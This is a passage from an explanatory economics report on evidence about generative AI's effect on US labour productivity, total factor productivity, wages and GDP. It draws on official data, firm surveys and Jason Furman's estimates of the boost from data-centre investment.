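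The longer trend is stronger evidence of an improvement. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. But generative AI was not widely used in the first half of the period since 2019. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the faster growth probably reflects causes that predate generative AI, and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far.

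Total factor productivity shows even less sign of an AI boom. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* data it grew by 1.6 percent in 2023, 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025, slowing as AI spread. Output per hour grew by 2.2 percent in 2025, so most of that increase came from more capital per hour and changes in the workforce. Ilian Mihov, an economist at INSEAD, went further, telling 冯 that by his calculations total factor productivity did not drive labour productivity growth in 2024 or 2025 and was falling in 2026. In the official figures, however, total factor productivity accounted for half of labour productivity growth in 2024. Mihov also spoke in July, before the strong third quarter and an upward revision to the second.

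Firms can also raise output per hour by working their existing staff and equipment harder. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the apparent technology boom disappears after an adjustment for how intensively firms use their resources, and also after a separate adjustment for hours. It adds that the current figures look nothing like those from the years when firms were building the internet.

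Firms report modest effects. According to Humlum and Vestergaard's summary, a survey by Yotzov and colleagues (2026) found that many firms had adopted generative AI but saw little effect on employment or revenue productivity. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment and Productivity*, which covers businesses in the bank's part of the Midwest and South, finds that AI is helping firms produce more with the staff they have. Most of these firms expect AI to cause little or no change in staffing over the next year.

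Workers have so far received only part of the national gain. Hourly pay rose 1.0 percent after inflation in the year to the third quarter, about half as fast as productivity, according to the Times of Oman. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), the Wells Fargo economist Nicole Cervi suggests pay is weak partly because few people are changing jobs. These figures alone can't show whether AI contributed to the fall in labour's share.

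### Building data centres and using AI

AI can also raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because companies spend so much on building data centres. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Furman thought that without this investment, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the lost growth, so the figure does not mean that growth would otherwise have been close to zero.

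*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much the AI boom has raised American GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. About 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which don't add to American output. In the simulation, the extra spending raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Adding the rise in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to about 0.6 percent.

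This is an effect on demand, and it could reverse. In the model, if the building boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. The simulation leaves out any productivity gains from using AI or from the new data centres.

Higher demand can nevertheless raise measured productivity for a while. In Furman's simulation, GDP rises by 0.6 percent while unemployment falls by 0.3 percentage points. If employment rises by about 0.3 percent, the rest of the extra output must come from longer hours or more output per hour, even though AI has not improved anyone's work. An adjustment for intensity of use should remove this kind of temporary gain.

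Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity as well, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July he told 冯 that AI might have contributed about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019. Productivity growth of 2.2 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent adds up to nearly 5 points over the same period, so by his estimate AI would account for about a tenth of the improvement.

He expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year. Under Hulten's rule, AI could add that extra percentage point a year for ten years if it cut labour costs by two-thirds on about 28 percent of all work. If firms also expanded their capital in step with output, roughly half that share of work would be enough. In the 2026 survey, workers reported saving about a quarter of their time on 8 percent of their work.
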